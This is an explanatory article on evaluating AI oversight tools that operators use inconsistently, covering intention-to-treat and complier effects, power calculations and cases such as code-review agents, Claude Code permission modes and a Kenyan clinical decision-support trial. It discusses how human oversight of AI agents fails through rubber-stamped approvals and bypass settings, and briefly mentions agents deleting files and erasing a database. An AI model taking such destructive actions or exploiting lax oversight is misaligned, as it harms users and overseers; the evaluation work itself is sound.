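# Estimating the effect of AI monitoring and oversight tools that operators use inconsistently

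## What an evaluation of a seldom-used monitoring tool tries to find out

A monitoring tool is any system that checks the work of an AI system or a person and can warn, block or ask for review. Some tools check the actions of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Others use AI to check human work, for instance by giving a second reading of a scan. Firms buy these tools and regulators increasingly expect them. Both want to know how many incidents the tools prevent, where an incident is a harmful outcome that a tool is meant to stop. Evaluators usually measure this with a randomised trial, in which they choose by lottery which cases get the tool and then compare the results.

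But people who have a tool do not always use it. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, call this "noncompliance" and count it among the most common complications in experiments. Much of the research on it concerns drugs that patients stop taking and training programmes that people never attend. The methods also apply, with some difficulty, to software that operators leave switched off.

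Suppose a firm uses AI agents for routine software work, such as changing settings, tidying databases and merging code. It buys a tool that reviews an agent's planned changes before they take effect. Each task has an operator, who decides whether to use the tool and whether to act on what it reports. A review takes a few minutes and operators are busy, so they use the tool on one task in ten, mostly when something about the task worries them. At the end of the year, management asks how much risk the tool removes.

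Arrangements like the imaginary firm's exist in practice. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes two kinds of code review inside the company. An automatic reviewer reads every proposed change, and many engineers also choose to run a review before they submit anything. According to the post, the optional kind is weak because people will bypass a defence that is slow or noisy. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of its coding agent Codex, describes a separate reviewer agent that examines risky actions only if the user has selected it. If the main agent is set never to ask for approval, the reviewer has nothing to review.

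### From an available tool to a prevented incident

Once an organization has bought a tool, several steps must all succeed for it to prevent an incident in a given case. The tool has to be available, and the operator or a setting has to invoke it. "Use" means only that the tool was invoked. Somebody then has to read the output and act on it, for example by stopping the agent or correcting its plan. The action also has to come in time and deal with the actual fault.

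*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar sequence in its definition of human oversight. People monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and the oversight is judged by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that test, a count of reviews or warnings measures activity near the start of the sequence.

The later steps fail often enough that an evaluation should not assume they succeed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the recorded steps of AI agents. With the usual verbose display, participants missed small errors that had a large impact. A redesigned interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An evaluator who measured only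 speed or confidence would have concluded that the redesign improved safety.

Interviews with working developers also support this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users of software agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is narrow, since twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. But the narrowness is useful because these were practised users in well-resourced organisations, and the researchers expect other users to find oversight harder. The failures that oversight is meant to prevent include deleted files and, in one well-known case, a database erased by an agent from the coding company Replit.

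Some tools can block an action without anyone having to read a warning. When the reviewer in OpenAI's feature denies an action, the system instructs the main agent to find a safer path or to stop and ask the user. In the imaginary firm, a warning affects the agent only if the operator acts on it. The effect of pressing the button there includes everything that happens after the press, so an accurate reviewer whose warnings operators dismiss could score the same as a mediocre one whose warnings they follow.

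### Three readings of management's question

The question "How much risk does the tool remove?" can mean three different things, and the three answers can differ widely when operators seldom use the tool.

Management may want to know the effect of offering the tool, which evaluators call the intention-to-treat effect. It compares a firm that puts the button on its screens, leaving operators free to press it or not, with the same firm without the button. The estimate includes the effect of skipped reviews. This suits a buyer, because the benefit of buying and installing the tool depends on how operators then use or neglect it.

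A buyer should still be careful with a figure from someone else's trial. The effect of offering a tool depends on take-up, the share of offered cases in which operators use it, and take-up can differ between settings. Athey and Imbens give the example of drug trials, where participants who know a drug is unproven may be more likely to stop taking it than later patients would be. They add that researchers generally presume the effect of the treatment itself generalizes better to other settings than the effect of assigning it, though no formal result proves this.

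The question may instead be what effect the tool has when operators use it. The tool's designer needs to know this. If incidents barely fall after a launch, either the reviews are poor or few people run them. The first problem calls for better detection, the second for a faster or quieter tool, and these remedies can conflict. OpenAI accepted a reviewer that catches somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people would bypass a noisy one. To weigh that tradeoff, a designer needs separate estimates of the effect of a review and the rate of use. The complier average causal effect is the effect of use in cases where operators use the tool because it was offered.

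If management is considering making reviews compulsory, it wants to know what would happen under a fixed rule of use, such as "review every task" or "review every task that touches customer data". This is the per-protocol effect, and policy makers need it whenever they intend to require that a tool be used as well as available. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Gaube and colleagues cite as a motive for their framework, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Nobody can estimate the effect of such a duty until someone specifies which cases it covers, when oversight must happen, and what the overseer must do with a warning. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that governance frameworks assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

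Which effect an evaluation should estimate depends on the decision being made, and only loosely on who is making it. A ministry that would subsidise tools without requiring anyone to run them is in the buyer's position, so it needs the effect of offering the tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating that effect for policy questions about deployment at scale, where uptake will vary.

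Medical statisticians disagree about whether all such questions should get equal prominence. Troxel and colleagues proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that journals print in the main text only the effects of assigning a treatment, whatever patients did afterwards, and move the rest to supplements. They worry that estimating an effect under conditions that never occurred requires assumptions the data cannot check. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues reply in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (2026) that patients and prescribers often need that kind of effect, and that estimating the effect of assignment also requires uncheckable assumptions once patients drop out and their results are missing.

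That last argument is weaker for the imaginary firm, which can record an incident on any task whether or not anyone reviewed it. Its estimate of the effect of offering the button is therefore more reliable. But that estimate doesn't help a firm decide on a compulsory rule, because an optional button's effect is not the effect of requiring its use.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians state these questions precisely in terms of potential outcomes. Before anyone decides whether to offer the operator the button, each task has two possible results, one with the offer and one without it. Let *Y* = 1 if the task ends in an incident and *Y* = 0 if it does not. Then *Y*(1) is the result with the offer, *Y*(0) is the result without it, and the effect of the offer on that task is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). An effect of −1 means that the offer prevented an incident, 0 that it made no difference,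 and +1 that it caused one, perhaps because a clean review made the operator careless.

No one can observe how the same task turns out both with and without the operator's review. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and Athey and Imbens start from it. If the operator reviewed a task and nothing went wrong, the tool may have prevented harm, or there may have been no danger. Evaluators therefore compare averages over many tasks rather than trying to measure the tool's effect on a single one.

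The averages are comparable only if people don't choose which tasks get the offer. Suppose the firm's system decides at random, as each task arrives, whether to show the button. Tasks with the button form the offered arm, and tasks without it form the control arm. The danger of the task and the operator's mood can't influence the random choice, so with enough tasks the two arms contain nearly the same mix of dangerous and harmless work. Outcomes in the control arm then estimate what would have happened in the offered arm without the tool.

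Randomisation determines who is offered the tool, but operators still choose whether to use it. Athey and Imbens stress that randomisation validates a comparison of the arms, not of groups that people sorted themselves into afterwards. The as-treated comparison, which compares reviewed tasks with unreviewed ones, is therefore not experimental, even when the data come from an experiment.

A further assumption is that offering the tool on one task doesn't affect the results of other tasks. Athey and Imbens call this assumption unrealistic in many settings, and it may not hold here either. A warning on Monday's task may teach the operator to spot the same fault on Tuesday's task, when the tool isn't offered. A firm concerned about this can randomize the offer by operator or team instead of by task.

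An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated before anyone chooses an estimation method. *Are estimands being correctly used?* lists the five parts of an estimand under the international guidance for clinical trials adopted in 2019: the treatments under comparison, the population, the outcome, the summary measure, and the handling of events after the start that disturb the comparison. For the firm, an operator skipping the review is such an event. All three readings of management's question can share an outcome (an incident) and a summary measure (the difference in incident risk), but they differ in the population and in how they handle skipped reviews.

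| Question | Tasks in the average | Comparison for each task |
|---|---|---|
| What does offering the tool do? | All tasks | Result with the offer, operators free to use it or not, minus result without the offer |
| What does using it do where operators use it? | Tasks that operators review because they have the offer | Result with a review, minus result without one |
| What would a fixed rule of use do? | All tasks in the rule's scope | Result if operators follow the rule, minus result without the tool |

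Fixing the estimand before seeing the data also keeps an evaluator from switching between estimands until one gives a favorable result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that the freedom to switch inflates the risk of false positives.

A control group "without the tool" may still use substitutes for it. In a diabetes trial that Keene and colleagues discuss, 19.7% of the patients on placebo received additional glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 4.0% to 9.1% of those on the drug under test, depending on the dose. Similarly, operators who lack a review button may read more of the agent's log by hand. The control arm then shows the risk under whatever checking they do instead.

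### Four types of task

Use also has potential values. For each task, these are whether the operator would use the tool with the offer and whether the operator would use it without the offer, which together give four types. *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) sets out these types for patients, and calls always-users "always takers" and never-users "never takers".

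| Type | With the offer | Without the offer | In the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Uses the tool | Does not | The operator is worried and presses the button if there is one |
| Never-user | Does not | Does not | The task looks harmless and the operator moves on |
| Always-user | Uses the tool | Uses the tool | The operator has a private copy and runs it regardless |
| Defier | Does not | Uses the tool | The operator ignores an official button but would have sought out the tool unprompted |

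The compliance type belongs to a task handled by a certain operator at a certain moment, rather than to a person as in a drug trial. The same operator may review a database deletion in the morning and approve a formatting fix without checking it after lunch. "Complier" is not a term of praise, and a never-user has not necessarily been negligent.

Always-users appear when the control arm can get the tool, or something like it, another way. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested an AI assistant, not a monitoring tool, and took snapshots of participants' answers every minute. It found direct signs of possible AI use in 6% of a control group that was supposed to work without AI, and abrupt jumps in word count in another 7%. Some participants who had the assistant built into their task and a tutorial on it did not use it.

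If the control arm truly has no access, the only two types left are those who would use the tool if they had it and those who would not. This simplifies the problem, but *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (2023) points out that nobody can observe who belongs to which type in the control arm. A control task that an operator would have reviewed looks the same as one that the operator would have ignored.

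### An invented trial

Suppose the firm runs the lottery over 40,000 tasks, with 20,000 in each arm, and operators cannot use the tool on control tasks. When they have access, operators use it on 10% of tasks, choosing the risky ones. The tool lowers the incident rate on these risky tasks from 6% to 3%. The remaining 90% of tasks have an incident rate of 1%, and operators do not review them. "Seen" marks what the firm's analyst can read from the records. "Hidden" marks what we know only because we invented the numbers.

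| | Tasks that operators would review | Tasks that they would not | Whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered arm, tasks | 2,000 (seen) | 18,000 (seen) | 20,000 (seen) |
| Offered arm, incidents | 60 (seen) | 180 (seen) | 240 (seen) |
| Control arm, tasks | 2,000 (hidden) | 18,000 (hidden) | 20,000 (seen) |
| Control arm, incidents | 120 (hidden) | 180 (hidden) | 300 (seen) |

The system logs every press of the button, so the analyst can divide the offered arm into tasks that operators reviewed and tasks they didn't. For the control arm, the analyst knows only that there were 300 incidents in 20,000 tasks, and can't tell that 120 of them occurred on tasks operators would have reviewed if they had been offered the tool.

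These figures are tidier than a real trial's would be. They contain no chance variation, so the arms match perfectly, and we assume that the firm records incidents equally well with and without a review. The two entries of 180 are equal because we also assume that having the button changes nothing on tasks where nobody presses it. A real analyst would have to justify that assumption, since an operator might grow careless just from knowing that the button is there.

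Even in the offered arm, the log records that a review ran, but not whether the operator read the result or acted on it. The 3% is therefore an average over operators who heeded warnings and operators who ignored them. Also, no one can tell which of the reviewed tasks that ended well would have gone wrong without the review.

The table, including its hidden cells, omits the risk on the other 90% of tasks if operators did review them. No operator in either arm reviewed such a task, so the trial has no data on the effect of review there. The risk might fall below 1%, stay the same, or rise if many needless warnings wore the operators down. A rule requiring review of every task would apply mostly to these tasks.

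## How operators use monitoring tools, and how use is recorded

In the invented trial, use is easy to count because the log records every button press. Real tools rarely produce such a clear sign of use. Some run automatically, and some display results when nobody is looking at the screen. Before calculating take-up, an evaluator has to choose which event counts as use and check that the software records it.

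### Five events that could count as use

The candidates lie along the sequence from an available tool to a prevented incident. For the firm's review button they look like this:

| Event | In the firm | What a log can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The button is on the operator's screen | Whether the software offered it on that task | Whether the operator noticed it |
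| Opened | The operator presses the button | The task, time and operator for each press | Whether a result came back in time |
| Displayed | The review appears on the screen | That the software delivered the result | Whether anyone looked at it |
| Read | The operator takes in what the review says | Indirect signs, such as scrolling or a rating | Whether the operator understood it |
| Acted on | The operator stops the agent or corrects its plan because of the review | That the plan changed after the review | Whether the operator would have changed it anyway |

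Counting presses is a suitable way to measure use of the firm's button. For a tool that runs automatically, such as the OpenAI reviewer that reads every proposed code change, counting each run as a use gives a take-up of 100%. That figure doesn't help an evaluator, because the only things that vary are whether people read the tool's output and whether they act on it. An estimate of the effect of use will also be wrong if the tool works through an event that the definition of use leaves out.

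Evaluators must also choose the unit for measuring use. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed trials of software that advises clinicians about particular patients. They defined uptake as the number of times clinicians used the software divided by the number of times they could have. Some trials counted alerts, some counted patients or visits, and some counted the clinicians who had used the software at least once. Average uptake was 26.1% for alerts, 32.9% for patients and 65.6% for clinicians. Each average comes from a different set of trials, but uptake would be expected to be higher when measured by clinician, because a clinician who uses a tool only once still counts as a user. If every operator in the imaginary firm pressed the button at least once a year, uptake by operator would be 100%, while uptake by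 task would still be 10%.

Average uptake across all the trials was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). The trials differed so much that this average is a poor forecast for any new tool. It may also be too high, since Kouri and colleagues expected trials with good uptake to be more likely to report it. Only 55 of the 443 trials that otherwise qualified for the review reported uptake. A reporting guideline published in 2011 asked for the figure, but the share of trials giving it barely rose, from 11.9% up to that year to 13.2% afterwards.

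Whether people act on a tool's advice needs to be measured separately from whether they receive it. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 randomised trials of software for patients with kidney disease. Much of the software interrupted doctors with alerts while they were writing prescriptions, whether or not they wanted them. In the five trials that gave figures, clinicians' adherence to the recommendations still ranged from 17% to 74%, and four trials reported nothing about adherence. The obstacles included alert fatigue, time pressure, poor training and software crashes.

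Some of these causes would also keep people from opening a tool, but Kouri and colleagues argue that the decision to use a system and the decision to follow it have different causes. In their review, the features that predicted uptake were different from those that earlier reviews had linked to effectiveness. Uptake was higher where the developers had checked the quality of the patient data behind the advice, and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the behaviour they wanted, such as the cost of a drug. The analysis was exploratory, so these findings are hypotheses for designers to test.

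### A review button in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that was much like the imaginary firm's. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied how clinicians used it between February and the start of October 2024. When a clinician pressed a single button in the electronic patient record, the software removed identifying details from the record of the visit and sent the rest to the language model GPT-4. Depending on how far the visit had got, the record could include symptoms, test results, a diagnosis and prescriptions.

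The clinician also chose one of four prompts to go with the record. The comprehensive consult returned several paragraphs on the diagnosis, the tests and any gaps in the examination. Clinicians found this too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a summarised consult of no more than a paragraph. A third prompt asked for a management plan, and a fourth, introduced in September, asked for a rating of the clinician's notes.

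Clinicians used AI Consult in 56,050 of 258,106 episodes of care (21.7%), with use rising from 4% to 47% over the eight months. Staff told the researchers that they were sceptical at first, with some fear of being replaced, but that training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool had changed their minds. The study had no comparison group that could separate these influences. The rise matters to an evaluator because a trial in the first month would have measured the effect of a tool that clinicians rarely used.

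The 56,050 episodes contained 75,519 requests to the model, because clinicians sometimes made more than one request in a visit. The paper's monthly table is labelled as a count of visits, but its months add up to 75,516, so it seems to count requests. Dividing September's figure of 20,085 by the number of visits that month would therefore overstate take-up.

About 23% of requests were for a management plan rather than a check on the clinician's work. A management plan gives the recommended treatment for a diagnosis the clinician has already entered and does not comment on the rest of the consultation. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI Consult catches wrong diagnoses should probably not count these requests as use.

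The log that Penda gave the researchers had seven fields: an episode number, the clinic, the date, whether the clinician used the tool, which prompt, how many times, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the response. It did not identify the clinician. A take-up of 47% could therefore mean that about half the clinicians used the tool on every patient, or that all of them used it on about half of their patients. The difference matters to a manager who wants to raise take-up, and to an evaluator deciding whether to randomise by clinician or by visit.

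To learn how clinicians used AI Consult, Obong'o and colleagues asked staff to walk them through a typical visit, and identified five decisions. The clinician decides whether to use the tool, which prompt to choose, whether to follow the response, whether to consult the tool again once test results arrive, and whether to adopt its treatment plan. The log records the first two decisions, and repeated requests hint at the fourth, but the log doesn't show whether clinicians followed the advice. A rating is the closest evidence that a clinician read a response, and clinicians rated only 31% of responses. Of those ratings, 99.5% were positive, but clinicians who found a response useless may have closed it without rating it.

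Even a record of what clinicians did next would not by itself show whether they used AI Consult well, because they were sometimes right to ignore its advice. The tool sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya, and one clinician described it classing a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

With Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the software asks for a check and the person supplies it. A permission prompt appears when the agent wants to do something that could cause harm, and the user approves or rejects the action. How often that happens depends on the permission mode, which the user can change at any time. Anthropic's documentation describes six:

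| Mode | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user gets a prompt before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits and common file operations in the working folder go ahead, and most other commands still bring a prompt |
| Plan | The agent studies the problem and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it |
| Auto | A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place |
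| Don't ask | The software refuses any action that the user has not permitted in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead without a prompt |

Users can also write allow-rules, which are standing permissions for a type of command. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the software approves matching actions without prompting the user. These approvals therefore involve no human decision to count.

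Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Only 5% allowed every shell command, but another 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent in practice. At some time, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

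These percentages have different denominators. The 97% is a share of the prompts that appeared, so it excludes actions that an allow-rule or bypass mode let through. The 62% is a share of users, and it includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once and otherwise checked each command. The 25% describes the mode in which sessions began, and users can switch modes later. All the figures come from the vendor's post explaining why it was replacing manual prompts as the default, and the post gives no sample sizes.

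Users could approve 97% of prompts whether or not they read them. Suppose that three commands in 100 deserve rejection. A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts and catch every bad command, while a user who rejected three in 100 at random would approve the same share and catch almost none. Anthropic comes close to treating the 97% as proof that users click without looking, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

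A comparison within the same product gives somewhat better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people do read and push back when the decision seems worth the effort. But many rejections may be requests for a revision rather than responses to danger, since the option for declining a plan is labelled "No, keep planning". To tell whether users approve commands because they are inattentive or because the commands are safe, someone has to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic knew this in an experiment with paid testers because it had planted a dangerous command.

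The detailed log has the same limitation. According to Anthropic's list of its fields, each permission decision produces a record with the time, the name of the agent's tool, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, which can be a configuration setting, an automatic script or the user. An analyst can therefore separate the approvals that people gave from the automatic ones, but cannot tell from these fields whether the user read the command. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, adds that an organisation must turn this logging on, and that by default it leaves out the details of each action. The default log can therefore show that a user accepted a shell command, but not whether the command listed files or deleted them.

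Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that approvals like these provide no oversight when a person must approve every output and does so routinely. On that view, an evaluator who counted each logged approval as a review would count many reviews that never took place.

The permission log can also omit scrutiny that took place. Anthropic's documentation recommends the accept-edits mode to people who would rather review changes in their editor afterwards. Such a user may read every line, but the log will contain only automatic approvals.

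Most of these figures describe a default that has since changed. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on several of its subscription plans, and in recent versions auto is the starting mode for interactive sessions on nearly all accounts. Unless the user changes the setting, a classifier now checks actions that a person would have checked under the old default. A firm that compared incidents before and after the switch would need to know which mode was in force for each action, not just whether the user kept the default.

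### Which cases operators choose to check

Operators in the imaginary firm review the tasks that worry them. Similarly, the Kenyan clinicians said they used AI Consult mainly for challenging or unclear cases and were likely to skip it when a case looked familiar. But in the interviews, 18 people described relying on the tool for many kinds of task, 10 used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision, and only six kept it for complex or ambiguous cases. The study didn't measure how difficult the cases were or what happened to the patients, so nobody can say how much riskier the checked visits were.

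Obong'o and colleagues warn that when clinicians choose whether to use the tool, those who are confident but wrong have no reason to do so, and it goes unused in some of the cases where it would help most. Penda designed version 2.0 of AI Consult with this problem in mind, and a later paper on a randomised trial describes that version.

Software developers also check code more closely when the stakes are higher. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers were strict with code that had to fit into an older system that other people relied on, and one read and approved every line. They were less strict with prototypes and demonstrations, and one was content to let the agent "run wild". In data that pooled both kinds of work, the heavily reviewed code would also be the code in which a mistake could do the most damage.

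Developers did much of this checking without using a review button. They set limits before the agent started, for instance by listing things it must never delete, worked out plans with it, and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Some looked closer only when a run took unusually long. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so not watching them may matter more now.

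The developers also sometimes misjudged risk. Several trusted the agent more when working with a library or programming language they did not know, because they could not judge its output. One had shipped a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A log would have recorded this as a complete review. In the clinics, an unfamiliar case was a reason to ask for a check, but unfamiliarity made it harder for these developers to do a real one.

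Boredom also affects which cases operators review. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one eventually didn't want to read any more. The researchers added a filter for features such as length, which the tutors liked because it let them pick the most stimulating conversations. Interesting conversations aren't necessarily risky, and a weekly quota doesn't determine which conversations get reviewed.

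In the invented data, operators are good at picking out the risky tasks. Real operators respond to danger as they perceive it, but also to deadlines, habit and tedium. A log of presses doesn't record these reasons. The firm could still record much of what an operator sees when deciding whether to review a task, such as the kind of action the agent proposes, the system it would touch and the number of tasks waiting. It has to record this for skipped tasks as well as reviewed ones, and at the time of the decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a busy operator's screen a year later.

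## The effect of offering the tool: intention-to-treat analysis

The simplest analysis of the invented trial, called intention-to-treat (ITT), doesn't use the log of button presses. It compares the incident rate across the whole offered arm, including the 18,000 tasks that nobody reviewed, with the rate in the control arm. The name comes from medicine, where analysts group patients by the treatment researchers intended them to have, regardless of what they took.

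### Calculating the effect

In the notation of potential outcomes, the ITT effect is

ITT = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)]

where E is the average over all tasks, with the offer in the first term and without it in the second. Thanks to the lottery, the offered arm's incident rate estimates the first average and the control arm's rate estimates the second:

240/20,000 − 300/20,000 = 1.2% − 1.5% = −0.3 percentage points

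Offering the button prevented 60 incidents in 20,000 tasks, which is 20% of the number expected without it. That is one incident prevented for every 333 offers, which a buyer can compare with the price.

An analyst would also have to allow for chance variation. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.012 × 0.988 + 0.015 × 0.985)/20,000, or about 0.115 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from a fall of 0.07 points to a fall of 0.53. This is evidence of some benefit, but the true benefit could be a quarter of the estimate or nearly double it.

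### What the comparison needs

The analyst must keep the random assignment intact. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, defines an ITT analysis as one that includes everyone who was randomised and keeps each of them in the group to which they were assigned. The offered arm's total therefore includes the 180 incidents on tasks where nobody ran the tool. The control arm contains the same sort of tasks, but the analyst can't identify them there to remove them. Removing these tasks from the offered arm alone would leave a set of risky tasks to compare with the control arm's ordinary mixture.

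The firm must also measure incidents the same way in both arms. If reviews uncover faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, the firm will record more incidents in the offered arm for the same amount of harm, and sixty such discoveries would hide the whole benefit.

Finally, the offer on one task must not change the results of tasks in the other arm. Suppose operators learn from the tool's warnings and so avoid 20 of the control arm's 300 incidents. The measured effect shrinks from 0.3 points to 0.2, although the tool now prevents more incidents in total. Spillover can also exaggerate the effect. If reviews leave operators with less time for control tasks, incidents in the control arm will rise and the tool will look better than it is.

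The ITT effect doesn't depend on any assumption about how the offer works. If having the button makes operators careless on tasks they don't review, the resulting incidents count against the tool, as a buyer would want.

### How low use shrinks the effect

When the control arm has no access and the offer changes nothing on unreviewed tasks, the ITT effect is take-up multiplied by the average effect on the tasks that operators review. In the firm, that is 10% × 3 percentage points = 0.3 percentage points. Statisticians call this dilution, because the average includes the 90% of tasks where nothing changed.

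Dilution makes an effect much harder to detect. A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of tasks needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the incident rates with and without the offer. Rates of 1.2% and 1.5% require about 23,000 tasks per arm, so the invented trial is slightly too small, with a power of about 74%.

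The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. If operators reviewed 5% of tasks instead of 10%, with the same effect on each, the firm would need about 98,000 tasks per arm and about twice as many reviews. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, similarly notes that 25% take-up requires 16 times as many offers and four times as many participants as full take-up.

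World Bank economist David McKenzie explains this inverse-square rule in *Power Calculations 101*. At 10% take-up, a trial needs 100 times the sample it would need if everyone took part. But the rule assumes that the effect of using the tool doesn't depend on who chooses to use it. McKenzie's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* shows that power falls less steeply as take-up drops when the people who would gain most are the most likely to take part.

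The firm's operators help the trial by picking risky tasks to review. Suppose that reviewing a harmless task has no effect. If operators pressed the button at random on 10% of tasks, only a tenth of their reviews would fall on risky work. The ITT effect would drop to 0.03 points, and the trial would need more than 2.5 million tasks per arm. But McKenzie also warns that those who need help most may be the least likely to seek it. For instance, a badly managed firm may not know that it is badly managed.

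One of McKenzie's remedies is to hold the lottery only among those who apply. The firm could let operators request reviews and then run a randomly chosen half of them. With incident rates of 6% and 3%, about 750 tasks per arm would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would measure the effect of a review on tasks that operators want reviewed, but the firm would have to refuse half of the requests.

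Evaluators can't always wait for use to rise, but a large trial can still detect an effect that low use has diluted. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial at UCLA of two AI scribes, tools that draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Doctors used them in only about 30% to 34% of visits over the whole study, and roughly 15% of the doctors given a scribe never used it. One scribe still cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care.

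### Randomising operators instead of tasks

The figure of 23,000 applies if the firm randomises each task separately. If it randomises operators instead, perhaps to limit spillover, each operator's tasks form a cluster with the same assignment. Tasks in a cluster tend to have similar results, since a careful operator has few incidents with or without the tool. Another task from the same operator therefore adds less information than a task from a different operator.

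To allow for correlation between outcomes from the same operator, evaluators multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. Here *m* is the number of tasks per operator and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between operators. With 100 tasks per operator and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, and the firm needs about 46,000 tasks per arm.

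A small correlation can change the conclusion. Suppose the invented trial had randomised 400 operators with 100 tasks each and recorded the same 240 and 300 incidents. The confidence interval would run from a rise of 0.02 points to a fall of 0.62, and would now include zero. The firm would have to recruit more operators, because running the trial for longer with the same ones would not solve the problem. At this correlation, an operator can never contribute more information than 100 independent tasks would, so 200 operators per arm can contribute no more than 20,000 independent tasks would.

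### The AI Consult trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised clinicians to test version 2.0 of AI Consult at Penda Health's 16 clinics. This version needs no button press. The model GPT-4o reads the record as the clinician fills it in and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians therefore did not have to decide to use the tool, but they could still ignore its advice.

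The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and included 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The lottery gave 52 of them the tool, and the other 51 used the same record system without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had the tool, so the trial did well at measuring outcomes the same way in both groups.

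Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the offered arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. The odds ratio is the odds of failure in the offered arm divided by the odds in the control arm, so a value below 1 favours the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

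Public accounts of the trial report different figures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. An NPR article, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures". The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds of treatment failure, although the arm with the tool had more actual failures.

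The most likely reason for the reversal is that the mix of clinics differed between the arms. The lottery had only 103 units across 16 sites, so chance could easily give one site more clinicians with the tool than another. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the offered arm and 9% in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

A result can reverse if the two arms draw different shares of their patients from each clinic. In an invented example, treatment at one clinic fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At another, the rates are 1% and 0.75%. The tool prevents a quarter of failures at both. But if the first clinic supplies 60% of the patients in the offered arm and only 30% of those in the control arm, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it.

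The adjusted analysis used a mixed-effects model, which allows each clinic and each clinician a different underlying failure rate. It relies largely on comparisons between clinicians at the same clinic. The model estimated a benefit from the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But it pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates aren't independent of one another.

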